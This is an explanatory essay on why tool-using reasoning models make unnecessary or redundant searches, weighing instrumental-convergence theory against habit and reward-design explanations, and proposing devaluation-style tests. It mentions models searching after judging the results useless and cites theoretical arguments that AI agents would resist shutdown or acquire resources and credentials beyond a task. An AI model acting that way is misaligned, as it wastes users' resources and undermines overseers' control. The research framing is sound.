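# Information gathering as an instrumental goal in tool-using reasoning models

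## What a tool-using reasoning model does with a question

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Many reasoning models can also call tools. A tool call is a structured request to an outside program, such as a search engine, a calculator or a code interpreter, and the program's output becomes part of the text the model works from. Tools help because a model's own knowledge is limited to its training text, and it often gets long arithmetic wrong without a calculator. But models also call tools they don't need. They look up facts they can already state, and they keep searching when the text they are working from already contains the answer. Researchers call this tool overuse, or over-searching when the tool is a search engine.

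Over-searching wastes time and money, and much of the research on it aims to reduce that waste. It also matters for a more theoretical reason. Writers on AI risk have argued since 2008 that capable agents will seek certain things, including information, whatever their goals are, because those things help with almost any goal. A model that runs a search it doesn't need might be a small, early case of this, but it might not be.

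### The tool-call loop

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained small open models to answer factual questions using a search engine. Their system shows the loop in a simple form. They instruct the model to reason inside one pair of markers each time it gets new information, to write a query inside another pair if it lacks some knowledge, and to write the answer inside a third pair once it needs no more information. When the model closes a query, a surrounding program halts it, runs the search and pastes the top three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into the text. The model then continues writing with those passages in its context.

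The loop ends when the model writes an answer or reaches a fixed limit on the number of actions. Until that limit, the model is neither required to search nor discouraged from searching, so it decides when to stop. Its instructions include the line "You can search as many times as you want." *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) similarly describes designs of this kind as running the loop until the model determines that it has enough information.

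Any language model's training text contains the answer to an easy question like "What is the capital of France?" many times. A tool-using reasoning model can write a line of reasoning and answer "Paris" without calling a tool. It can also search for "capital of France" and answer after reading a passage that names Paris, or search again to confirm the passage before answering. All three approaches give the same answer, but each search takes more time and computation.

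A hard question can lead the model to search several times. In one example from Jin and colleagues, the question asks for the city and state of birth of the singer behind the women's fragrance "Curious". The model is Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It first searched for the fragrance and found a passage naming Britney Spears. It could then have recalled her birthplace from memory, but it searched for "Britney Spears birthplace" and found McComb, Mississippi. Although it now had the full answer, it searched a third time, for the location of McComb, and read that McComb is a city in Pike County, Mississippi, before answering.

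Jin and colleagues agree that the second search had already supplied enough. They interpret the third as self-verification that raised the model's confidence in its conclusion. That may be right, but the interpretation fits poorly with the model's written reasoning. Before the third search, the model wrote that it still had to find out which city and state "McComb, Mississippi" was, although the phrase contains both. Double-checking and confusion would have led to the same query. One transcript isn't enough to determine which occurred, especially since a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its next step.

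### Training on final answers

A model's habits in this loop come largely from training. The trainers take a question with a known answer and have the model run through the full loop several times. The model picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. One may answer from memory, another may search once, and another four times. A simple program scores each final answer 1 if it matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then changes the parameters slightly to make attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Researchers call the difference between an attempt's score and the average its advantage. The process repeats for thousands of questions.

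Jin and colleagues tried both this method, called group relative policy optimization, and an older one called proximal policy optimization, which uses a learned prediction of the score instead of the group average. They used the older method for their main results. In both, the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct, which is known as an outcome-only reward.

The parameter update applies to everything the model wrote during an attempt, including its queries, but not to the passages the search engine returned. Queries are not graded individually, so when an attempt ends in the right answer, the reward does not distinguish a search that found the crucial fact from one that added nothing. On the question about the capital of France, if the model answers "Paris" in every attempt in the group, every attempt scores 1 and none beats the average, so the question does not push the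 model towards the shorter route. On the question about the fragrance, attempts that search will succeed more often than attempts that guess, so training pushes the model towards searching.

Jin and colleagues found that a seven-billion-parameter model trained with a search engine gave the exact answer 43.1% of the time on average across seven sets of questions, compared with 27.6% for the same model after similar training without one. The number of searches also rose as training went on. Many of the questions need a search, so this rise is not in itself overuse.

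### Unnecessary calls, redundant calls and tool underuse

*SMART* (2025) defines tool overuse as relying on tools for a task the model could have completed with its parametric knowledge (what its parameters already store). In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide over-searching into cases where the model should not have searched at all and cases where it should have stopped sooner.

A tool call is unnecessary if the model could have answered the question reliably without it, as with a search for the capital of France. A lucky guess doesn't count as reliable. Tang and colleagues have the model attempt each question several times with the search engine switched off, and they class the question as needing no search only if enough of those attempts succeed. The result depends on the model and when it is tested, as well as on the question. In one of their training runs, the share of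 questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so some searches that were needed early in the run later became unnecessary.

A redundant call is one made after the model has already gathered enough evidence to answer. The third search in the fragrance example is redundant, and another of the *Search-R1* transcripts has two redundant searches. The question was what profession Chris Jericho and Gary Barlow have in common. After one search the model noted that Jericho is a wrestler, musician, author and actor, and after a second it noted that Barlow is a singer, songwriter, musician and record producer. That was enough to answer "musician", but the model searched for their common profession and then looked up Jericho's profession again before answering. Because a question can need a tool and still lead to redundant calls, counting only unnecessary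 calls would miss part of the waste.

The opposite failure, tool underuse, is common. A model answers without a tool it needed, as when a small model multiplies two long numbers without using the available calculator and gets the product wrong. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) sorts questions by whether a given model needed the tool and whether it called it. On arithmetic, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, needed the calculator and failed to call it in 39.0% of cases. Qwen3-8B leaned towards overuse on the same kind of task, making unnecessary calls in 38.2% of cases. The smaller Qwen3-4B leaned towards underuse on arithmetic and overuse on factual questions. The tendency to call tools therefore varies with both the model and the task.

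A related mistake is to search but give up too early. In one *Search-R1* question, the model had to name the award for which a book-length expansion of the article "Is Google Making Us Stoopid?" was a finalist. Its searches returned only passages about the article itself, and it answered "National Magazine Award" instead of the correct answer, the Pulitzer Prize.

The risk of underuse also makes overuse harder to fix. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that when a prompt discourages tool calls, models make fewer calls on both easy and hard tasks, and accuracy falls most on the hard ones.

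### Instrumental convergence

An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. People buy plane tickets to get somewhere, and, as GreaterWrong's *Instrumental convergence* points out, a full plane is not evidence that its passengers have a drive to own tickets. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show tendencies such as self-protection and acquiring resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) explained that a chess-playing robot, his stock example, would resist being switched off because it could then play no more chess. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual form, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some things raise the chance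 of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Bostrom includes information among the instrumental goals. An agent that knows more tends to choose better, and I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under standard assumptions, evidence that takes no resources to obtain never lowers the expected value of a decision. But Bostrom attaches conditions that matter a good deal for search engines. Information that could never change any decision is useless to an agent that values it only as a means, and an agent may prefer to have less knowledge when acquiring it takes time or effort. He was also writing mainly about a hypothetical superintelligence rather than a model like Qwen2.5-7B.

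### What the extra calls might be

One explanation is that repeated searches are a sensible means to an end. A model's memory is fallible, a search might catch a mistake, and neither the instructions nor the reward in a system like *Search-R1* penalizes searching. Bostrom describes an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can keep counting them, because each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. If nothing else it could do is worth more, it never stops checking. On this view, the third search about Britney Spears is the same behavior on a very small scale.

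Models also keep searching when they have judged the search to be useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a search tool and made it fail by returning paragraphs that belonged to other questions. Where the researchers recorded the models' judgments, the models labelled the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven models went on to answer at most 7% of the questions, and otherwise they mostly searched until they ran out of actions. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them unprompted, but it got 114 right when the researchers forced it to answer there.

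The basic instructions mentioned neither the limit on actions nor that an unanswered question would count as wrong, which may explain the models' behavior under them. Even when Zhang and colleagues stated both, though, the smaller models mostly waited until the last permitted action to answer, which looks more like obeying a deadline than weighing evidence.

Results like these favour a different explanation, that the extra calls are products of training or plain errors. When Tang and colleagues trained a search model with an outcome-only reward, attempts without any search fell to nearly zero by step 50, while the share of redundant searches rose towards 50%. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), top models given only irrelevant tools still called one about 19.8% of the time. The two explanations are partly compatible, though. Training may have strengthened searching because it was useful,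 and according to GreaterWrong, plain reinforcement without planning could lead a system to behaviour that resembles an instrumental strategy. The dispute is over whether the behaviour now persists because of the expected benefit of the next search or because searching worked before.

The most worrying possibility is that over-searching belongs to a wider tendency to acquire resources. The two are closely related in theory. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, starts from the observation that most goals require physical and computational resources, and Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, counts information alongside resources as a way for an agent to increase its power. But looking up McComb with a search engine that the user supplied is very different from taking a password that nobody offered. Philosophers also dispute whether agents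 that seek useful things will seek power. Tarsney notes that Gallow accepts some convergent instrumental goals but doubts that power-seeking is one of them.

These views imply different behavior when a model's circumstances change. If each search incurs a penalty, a model that searches for good reason should drop its least useful searches first, while one that searches out of habit would keep making them for a while. If the model can acquire permissions or credentials instead of Wikipedia passages, a general pull towards resources gives reason to expect it to take more than the task needs, while a habit of searching gives no particular reason to expect this.

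## The case that almost any goal gives a reason to gather information

Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella loses nothing by checking the forecast first. If the forecast changes their mind, they probably avoid a mistake, and if it doesn't, they do what they would have done anyway. The same is true of someone choosing a surgeon or a chess move. The case for treating over-searching as an instrumental goal starts from this idea. Information is useful for very different goals, so any agent that plans well has a reason to gather it, and that would include a language model with a search engine. Decision theorists have formalized this idea, and their version includes a rule for when to stop gathering information.

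### Why free information cannot hurt

Good's 1967 theorem is that learning the result of a free experiment before choosing among several acts never has a lower expected utility than choosing among the same acts at once. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities the agent gives them, where an outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent wants it. The theorem assumes that the agent always takes the act with the highest expected utility. It also assumes that the agent updates correctly, meaning that its new probability for any claim equals its old probability for that claim given what it has learned.

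The proof is short. Let A be the act the agent would choose without looking. One thing it can do after looking is ignore the result and choose A anyway, and this has exactly the same expected utility as choosing A at once. If the possible results are e1, e2 and so on, then

EU(A) = P(e1) × EU(A given e1) + P(e2) × EU(A given e2) + ...

But the agent can see the result first and then take whichever act is best. That act is at least as good as A, since A is still available. So if we replace each "EU(A given e)" on the right with the expected utility of the best act given that result, the sum rises or stays the same. The new sum is the expected utility of looking first. It is strictly higher than the original sum if some result that might occur would make another act better than A.

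Suppose a model has two candidate answers to a question and gives the first a 90% chance of being right. Answering from memory, it picks the first and is right 90% of the time. It can also run a search that never misleads. When the second answer is right, the search has a 50% chance of returning a passage that proves it. In all other cases the results are inconclusive. So 5% of the time (half of 10%), the model finds the proof and correctly switches to the second answer. In the other 95% of cases it keeps the first answer, which is right in 90 of every 95. Searching therefore raises accuracy from 90% to 95%, even though it changes the answer only one time in twenty.

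Ramsey proved the result decades before Good, in a note he left unpublished, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

### Agents with unknown goals

Good's theorem applies to each agent separately. Tarsney provides a way to compare agents whose goals we don't know, which we need in order to say that almost any goal gives a reason to gather information.

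He describes the agent's situation as a decision tree. Some forks in the tree are choices and others are chance events with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each choice it might reach. Each strategy yields a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome, so from any point in the tree the agent can bring about any of a set of lotteries.

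The model with two candidate answers can end up giving a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer. Without a search, giving the first answer is a lottery with a 90% chance of being right and a 10% chance of being wrong, giving the second reverses those odds, and declining guarantees no answer. The model can also get mixtures of these lotteries by choosing among the three options at random.

Tarsney represents the agent's goals as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number between 0 and 1. He treats this function as random because we don't know what it is. He assumes that swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a function more or less likely, so no outcome is favored in advance. He also assumes that every region of possible utility functions has some chance of containing the agent's. He excludes only agents that value all outcomes equally, since they would have no goals.

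A "random agent" is an expected-utility maximizer that has a utility function of this kind and breaks ties at random. Suppose it chooses between two positions in a tree, one of which ranks higher by some standard, such as power. The standard is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution of goals that meets Tarsney's conditions.

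He then defines power by the lotteries an agent can reach. On his first definition, inclusion, a position gives more power than another if its set of lotteries contains all of the other's and some more. His second definition, interiority, also requires that the smaller set not touch the edge of the larger one. With three outcomes, we can draw all possible lotteries as points in a triangle, where each corner stands for the certainty of one outcome. Each set of lotteries is then a region of the triangle. Inclusion allows the smaller region to share part of the larger one's border, while interiority requires a margin all the way round.

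His Proposition 1 is that inclusion is strictly but not absolutely convergent, and that it is weakly convergent if we also count cases where the two sets are the same. An agent with the larger set can do anything it could have done with the smaller one, so it never does worse. For any extra lottery, some utility functions rank it above everything in the smaller set, and the agent has some chance of having one of them. An agent with any other utility function is at worst indifferent, in which case it is equally likely to choose either set. Overall, the agent therefore chooses the larger set more than half the time.

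Proposition 2 is that interiority is absolutely convergent. The agent's favorite lottery in the smaller set has a margin around it, so an agent in the better position can move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more and get a strictly better lottery. This works for every agent that prefers some outcome to another.

The argument extends to information by the same step as in Good's proof. An agent that receives free information can still ignore it, so the agent keeps every lottery it had before and may gain others. Tarsney concludes that his two propositions cover the claim that gathering information is a convergent instrumental goal.

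### Information compared with compute

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. In the example, a search adds two lotteries, one with a 95% chance of a right answer and a 5% chance of a wrong one, and another with those odds reversed. An agent that wanted right answers would gain, and so would a saboteur that wanted wrong ones, since it could now be wrong 95% of the time instead of 90%. The search serves opposite goals, which is what convergence means. But an agent that most wanted to give no answer would gain nothing, because it could already decline with certainty. Declining with certainty is a corner of the triangle, and a corner can't lie in the interior of any region, so this search satisfies inclusion but fails interiority.

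Some searches don't satisfy strict inclusion. If no possible result would let the agent bring about a new lottery, the sets of lotteries available with and without the search are identical. The only guarantee that holds for all free information is that a random agent is at least as likely to search as not, which is also true of an agent that decides by flipping a coin.

All-purpose resources such as money, energy and compute (processing power) may do better. Tarsney suggests that they can satisfy interiority because they raise an agent's chance of success at whatever it attempts, though he admits that this takes "quite a bit of idealization". But interiority fails whenever the agent could already guarantee some outcome in the poorer position, as the model could by declining to answer, and extra compute doesn't change that.

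Still, the difference affects which risks agents will accept. Tarsney imagines an agent that can stay where it is or run a small risk of a bad outcome in exchange for a likely move to a more powerful position. If the new position is better by interiority, every agent with preferences will accept the risk, provided it is small enough. If it is better only by inclusion, only some agents will accept any risk. If only the weak relation holds, perhaps none will. So where its idealized conditions hold, the theory gives a firmer reason to expect agents to accept a risk to get compute than to run one more search. Whether an interest in information leads to an interest in compute is a separate question.

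### The price of a search

Real searches take time, and often other resources. The value of information, an idea that Ronald Howard developed in 1966, is the expected gain from deciding after seeing a piece of information instead of before, minus the resources used to get it. In *Expected value of information*, Tomasik (2007) warns that it can be misleading to treat this gain as the change in expected value before and after learning. Someone who learns that their flight has been cancelled has worse prospects than they thought, but they're better off knowing because they can book another. The right comparison is between what they will do with the news and what they would have done without it.

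Suppose the model receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its expected reward is 0.90 from memory and 0.95 after a search. Searching is then worthwhile only if the penalty for it, subtracted from the reward, is less than 0.05. The model should search if the penalty is 0.01, but if it is 0.08, the model should answer from memory, even though it will be wrong twice as often.

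The same arithmetic gives a rule for when to stop searching. If the first search finds nothing, the first answer is a little more likely to be right, which leaves less doubt for a second search to settle. The numbers below assume that each search has an independent 50% chance of finding the proof if the second answer is right.

| Searches so far, none finding the proof | Chance that the first answer is right | Expected gain from one more search |
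|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 0.050 |
| 1 | 94.7% | 0.026 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 0.014 |
| 3 | 98.6% | 0.007 |

With a penalty of 0.02 per search, the model should search once, search again if the first search finds nothing, and then answer. Once a search finds the proof, another search gains nothing, because no result could change the answer. The agent should then answer if searching carries any penalty, and is indifferent between searching and answering if it carries none.

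An agent can't always judge a search's value by looking only one search ahead. In the *Search-R1* question about the "Curious" fragrance, the first search produced the singer's name, which didn't answer the question but was worth finding because it made the next step possible. An agent therefore has to compare whole strategies, which is one reason to set the problem out as a tree. But this reasoning doesn't justify the third search in that example. The model had already retrieved "McComb, Mississippi", and if it treated the passage as certain, no later step depended on the search.

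The last column of the table never quite reaches zero, so a model with some remaining doubt and no penalty or limit on searches would search forever, much like Bostrom's agent recounting its 32 paperclips. An outcome-only reward doesn't penalize searches, even though they take the user's time and money, so a good reasoner could over-search under such a reward. But convergence leads to this only if the model has a doubt that the next search might settle and expects to gain more from that search than it loses by making it. Once the doubt is gone, an agent has no reason to prefer another search, even without a penalty, so convergence can't explain a model that nearly always makes one. A search can also hurt the model without an explicit penalty if the number of actions is fixed, because using the last action to search leaves the model unable to answer.

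### How little the theorems predict

Several philosophers doubt that we can learn much about what agents will do from convergence arguments. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that Bostrom wrongly infers that something would be rational to pursue from the fact that it would be valuable to have. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. He also imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for it to improve its own mind first, because that would delay the delivery. This objection is right, and it applies directly to search, where an agent in a hurry should often settle for what it knows.

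Another of Gallow's results looks more damaging. He proves that if an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, then for any two acts in a one-off decision, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. If the two acts are "search" and "answer now", there seems to be no convergence on searching.

More plans can begin with a search than skip it, because a model can respond to the result in different ways. Consider a model with two possible answers and a search with two possible results. Two of its plans skip the search, one for each answer. Four begin with it: the model can give the first answer whatever the result, give the second whatever the result, follow the result, or go against it. In a comparison of any two of these six plans, each may be equally likely to be better. But if each of the six has the same chance of being the best, the model will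 begin by searching two times in three, because four of the six plans start that way.

Gallow accepts this kind of reasoning. He shows that random agents lean towards choices that leave them more choices later. He uses a game in which an agent can either take today's prize and stop or wait for tomorrow's. Every plan except taking the first prize involves waiting. When a commenter raised another decision online, Gallow said he was not at all confident what random agents would do in it, but he stood by the narrower result about pairs of plans.

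The objection is still right that the lean toward gathering information may be slight and that other things can outweigh it. More options take longer to think through, and Gallow sees nothing irrational in wanting a curated list. An agent might also like or dislike searching for its own sake. Tarsney grants that such preferences would probably prevent any goal from being absolutely convergent. A model that liked searching would search a great deal, but not as a means to another goal.

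Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws a distinction close to Gallow's and adds that agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He is objecting to the argument that AI systems will disempower humanity, which depends on the much stronger claim that they will pursue power to a catastrophic degree. His objection has less force against searching. Looking up a birthplace harms nobody, so an agent with scruples has little reason not to do it except the resources it uses.

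Thorstad's objection to the mathematics is more fundamental. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that in a range of situations most reward functions favor keeping options open and avoiding deactivation. "Most" is measured by shuffling a reward function's rewards among the possible states and counting how many of the shuffled versions favor having more options. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one, because his upbringing didn't shuffle his values at random. Training need not shuffle a model's values at random either.

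Tarsney was responding in part to an earlier version of this critique, Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and he concedes that he has given no argument that the goals of real AI systems are anything close to random. The dispute matters less than it might seem for a model trained to answer questions. We know roughly that its training rewarded right answers, so we can work out what a search is worth without treating the goal as random. Convergence adds the prediction that searching should also be useful to models trained for other tasks, such as trading shares or writing persuasive essays.

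Perhaps the most awkward result is Tarsney's own proof that no standard can rank every pair of positions and still be even weakly convergent. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One position lets the agent eliminate any outcome it likes, leaving the other nine equally likely. A second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the other nine prefers the first position, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that wants one outcome and no other prefers the second, which gives it 1/4 instead of 1/9. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which position a random agent is more likely to prefer.

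The same difficulty arises when searching costs money. An agent that searches knows more but has less money than one that doesn't, so each can reach lotteries the other can't. Propositions 1 and 2 then no longer apply, and the agent's choice depends on what it wants and how strongly. Tarsney accepts that real options will rarely if ever be related by inclusion or interiority. He argues that an idealized result can still be informative, as Good's theorem is, even though information is never or almost never free. He also thinks convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, but access to a search engine doesn't give an agent that chance.

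### When looking makes an agent worse off

Good's theorem has exceptions even when gathering information seems to have no downside. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". Wheeler describes the traditional reply, which is that learning has a hidden downside in each supposed exception. Once that downside is counted, the agent again has to weigh it against the benefit of a better choice.

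Gallow describes a case in which, on the orthodox view of planning, an agent should give up paperclips to avoid learning something. A predictor that is never wrong has studied the agent's program. If it predicted that the agent would hand over one paperclip at the end of a game, it gave the agent 100 paperclips in advance, and otherwise it gave none. Before the end, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. If it learns the prediction, it has no reason to hand over the last paperclip, so the predictor will have foreseen a refusal and the agent finishes with nothing. If it stays ignorant, and chooses whatever it would be happiest to learn it had chosen, it hands the paperclip over and finishes with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9. In this case, whether the agent looks is correlated with how many paperclips it already has, and Good's theorem assumes that there is no such connection.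 The exception hardly matters for search, because a 2018 copy of Wikipedia has the same contents whether or not a model is about to search it.

The assumption of correct updating matters much more. The theorem can hold even when a source is unreliable. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends it to agents that learn from uncertain evidence, provided they adjust their beliefs by the appropriate rule. In the earlier example, the model is 90% sure of its first answer. If the search also returns a passage supporting the second answer one time in ten when the first is right, such a passage now appears 14% of the time. It is misleading in 9 of every 14 cases, so a model that updated correctly would keep its first answer, and the search would neither help nor harm it.

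A model that believed whatever it read would fall from 90% accuracy to 86%, even if searching used no resources. Researchers have also measured losses from tool use in real models. Good's proof fails here at the step where the agent acts as if it had not looked. In a loop like *Search-R1*'s, the model still has the passage in its context when it answers, so it may be unable to give the answer it would have given without the passage.

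## The case that over-searching is an error or a habit, not a goal

A model that over-searches might be acting out of habit, like someone who usually takes the bus and still checks the timetable during a week when a friend is driving them to work. The timetable can't change anything they do that week. The model might also have had no reason to limit its searches, or have failed to recognize that it knew the answer. Or it might value information for its own sake, as people sometimes do. None of these explanations requires the model to pursue information as a means to its goals, and each predicts something different about when the searching will stop.

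### No penalty for calling

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* gives the simplest explanation. The paper treats each decision as a choice between answering from memory and calling a tool. Let ΔP be the amount by which the call raises the chance of a right answer, and ΔC the extra time or computation it uses. R is the reward for a right answer, and λ is the weight that the reward puts on saving resources. Calling the tool is then worthwhile only if

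ΔP > (λ / R) × ΔC

This is the familiar rule that a call's expected gain must exceed its penalty. An outcome-only reward sets λ to zero, so the right-hand side becomes zero and any gain justifies a call, even a one-in-ten-thousand increase in the chance of a right answer. The paper calls this "rational overuse" because the fault is in the reward, not the model's judgment.

This explanation overlaps with the instrumental one, since both treat tool calls as useful for getting right answers. But the inequality only describes which behavior would earn the most reward, and training could produce that behavior in a model that never compares a call's expected gain with its downside. The explanation's main prediction is that a model retrained with a penalty for each call should learn to make fewer calls.

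A missing penalty can't explain every unnecessary call, though. An outcome-only reward is neutral toward calls that don't change the chance of a right answer, but it already discourages calls that lower it. Yet the same paper reports that access to a Python interpreter lowered accuracy on easy grade-school math problems by about 3 to 14 percentage points on average, depending on the group of models. Some of this drop may be an artifact, because the paper classed problems as easy if the model had done well on them without tools, and some of those successes were probably luck. If the rest is real, some models tend to use the tool in ways that their reward should have discouraged.

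### Misjudged knowledge

A model can only act on its own estimate of ΔP, which may be wrong. The paper's second explanation is that models underestimate what they know and trust tools too much. In the earlier example, the model was right 90% of the time from memory and 95% after a search. Suppose it believed that its memory was right 60% of the time and that a search always gave the right answer. It would expect a gain of 0.40 when the true gain was 0.05, and it would search even if the penalty were 0.30.

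On this view, the model would stop over-searching if its estimate of its own knowledge were accurate. A penalty on searching would help only where it exceeded the model's inflated estimate of the search's benefit, and a penalty that large could also suppress searches the model needed.

The paper measured what models know by having them attempt each math problem 1,024 times without tools. A model that judged its knowledge well should call tools less often on problems it nearly always solves without them. But the number of calls stayed roughly flat as the success rate rose, and Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time.

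The paper takes this as evidence of misjudgment, but a model that judged its knowledge perfectly and then ignored the judgment would produce the same flat line. The paper reduced overuse by training models to prefer correct attempts with few tool calls over attempts with many, but this training would work whether the overuse came from a habit or a mistaken belief. The experiments also covered only code interpreters and math, so the results may not carry over to search.

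*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* examines whether models make extra calls because they can't tell when a tool is needed, or because they can tell but don't act on it. It favors the second explanation, because a simple classifier could predict fairly accurately from a model's internal activations, before the model wrote anything, whether it would need the tool. The model may not be able to use that information, but its presence makes ignorance a less convincing explanation for the extra calls.

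### Habit and the devaluation test

The same paper describes the default behavior of the models it tested as "tools are available, therefore use them". If that is literally true, over-searching is a habit in which the models call a tool because it is available, regardless of what they expect to learn from it.

Psychologists have faced the same problem with animals. A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or because pressing led to food in the past. As long as the rat still likes the food, both explanations predict that it will press.

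Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, distinguished goal-directed action from habit by making the food worthless to the rats that had worked for it. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type for free. They then taught one group an aversion to the food it had earned and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats got the lever back, those averse to the earned food pressed less than the control rats.

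Perez and Dickinson (2019) explain the procedure in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*. The foods were sugar and grain pellets, and the experimenters created the aversion by making the rats ill after they ate one of the two foods. Since both groups had been ill, illness alone can't explain the difference. The lever delivered nothing during the final test. If it had still delivered pellets, the rats could have discovered by pressing that the result was now unpleasant. Without the pellets, they had to combine what they had learned in training, that pressing produces this pellet, with their new dislike of it.

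Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it declines when its outcome loses value in this way, and habitual if it continues. Rats show both patterns. Perez and Dickinson report that the earliest devaluation experiments all failed to reduce pressing. Those experiments used a lever that gave a reward only after some time had passed, so pressing faster than a certain rate brought no extra rewards. Adams and Dickinson used a lever that rewarded each press with a fixed probability. When later experimenters made rewards equally frequent on both kinds of lever, only rats trained on the fixed-probability lever pressed less after devaluation. Dickinson proposed in 1985 that animals learn what an action produces from the correlation between how often they act and how often they are rewarded.

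If the same were true of language models, outcome-only training would readily produce habits. An attempt can earn a reward of at most 1 however many searches it contains, so beyond some point more searching brings no more reward. Once a model searches in every attempt, its training no longer includes examples of what happens when it doesn't search. The model that Tang and colleagues trained had nearly reached this point by step 50. This is only an analogy, because the algorithms that train language models may not learn as rats do, but it gives the habit explanation a plausible mechanism.

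### Stored values and planning

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan explained the two patterns by two ways of working out what an action is worth. A model-free system stores one number for each action in each situation, which summarizes the reward that has tended to follow. The number for pressing the lever might be 1. Because it doesn't record which food the rat received, it stays at 1 when the rat comes to dislike the pellet, and falls only after further experience of pressing.

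A model-based system stores what each action leads to, for example that pressing a lever delivers a pellet and that going to the food tray obtains it. It calculates the value of pressing by following this chain to its end, so if the pellet becomes worthless, pressing immediately becomes worthless too.

Planning of this kind adapts faster, but it takes more computation, and errors build up along a long chain. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain relies on whichever system gives the more certain estimate in a given case. Early in training this is the planner, because it makes better use of limited experience. After a lot of training the stored values become more reliable, and they take over for actions several steps from the reward. This fits the finding that devaluation reduces lever pressing after moderate training but not after extensive training with one lever and one food. Rats that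 learn two actions for two different foods stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Under the theory, this is because their experience is spread more thinly.

The training in *Search-R1* is model-free in the sense that it strengthens whatever the model wrote in successful attempts, without requiring it to predict what a search will return. The trained model is not necessarily limited to habit, though. Unlike a stored value for each action, a language model can read in its prompt that searches are now expensive and reason about what to do. We can learn whether it searches out of habit or in pursuit of a goal only by changing what a search is worth and observing what it does.

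### How to devalue a tool call

The closest equivalent to Adams and Dickinson's test is to give the model the answer in advance. Experimenters sometimes devalue a food pellet by letting the rat eat its fill beforehand, and putting the answer in the model's context similarly reduces the value of searching for it. Since a model might reasonably check an answer from an unknown source, the experimenter should supply the passage that the search would have returned. A control condition would supply an equally long passage that answers a different question. If the model searches equally often in both conditions, its searching doesn't depend on what it still needs to find out.

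Another way is to tell the model that tool calls carry a penalty. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* includes a prompt that describes tools as expensive and tells the model to use them sparingly. A model might obey that instruction without weighing whether each call is worthwhile. It would be more informative to state how many points each call loses and see whether the model drops the calls that gain less than that and keeps the rest.

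An experimenter can also make the tool useless. This changes what calling it produces rather than how much the result is worth, but goal-directed behavior should respond to both. A model that has to discover the failure for itself has good reason to try the tool a few times, which makes repeated calls harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by recording the models' judgments of the results, and found that models kept calling a search tool after labelling its output useless.

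In all these tests, the first call after the change is the most informative, because later calls may reflect what the model has learned from the new results, much as a rat would learn from pellets delivered during the test.

### Information wanted for its own sake

Even a search that can't affect the answer might be goal-directed if the goal is the information itself. *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning* (Embrey, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of people wanting to know the outcomes of future events they can't change. Psychologists call such information non-instrumental.

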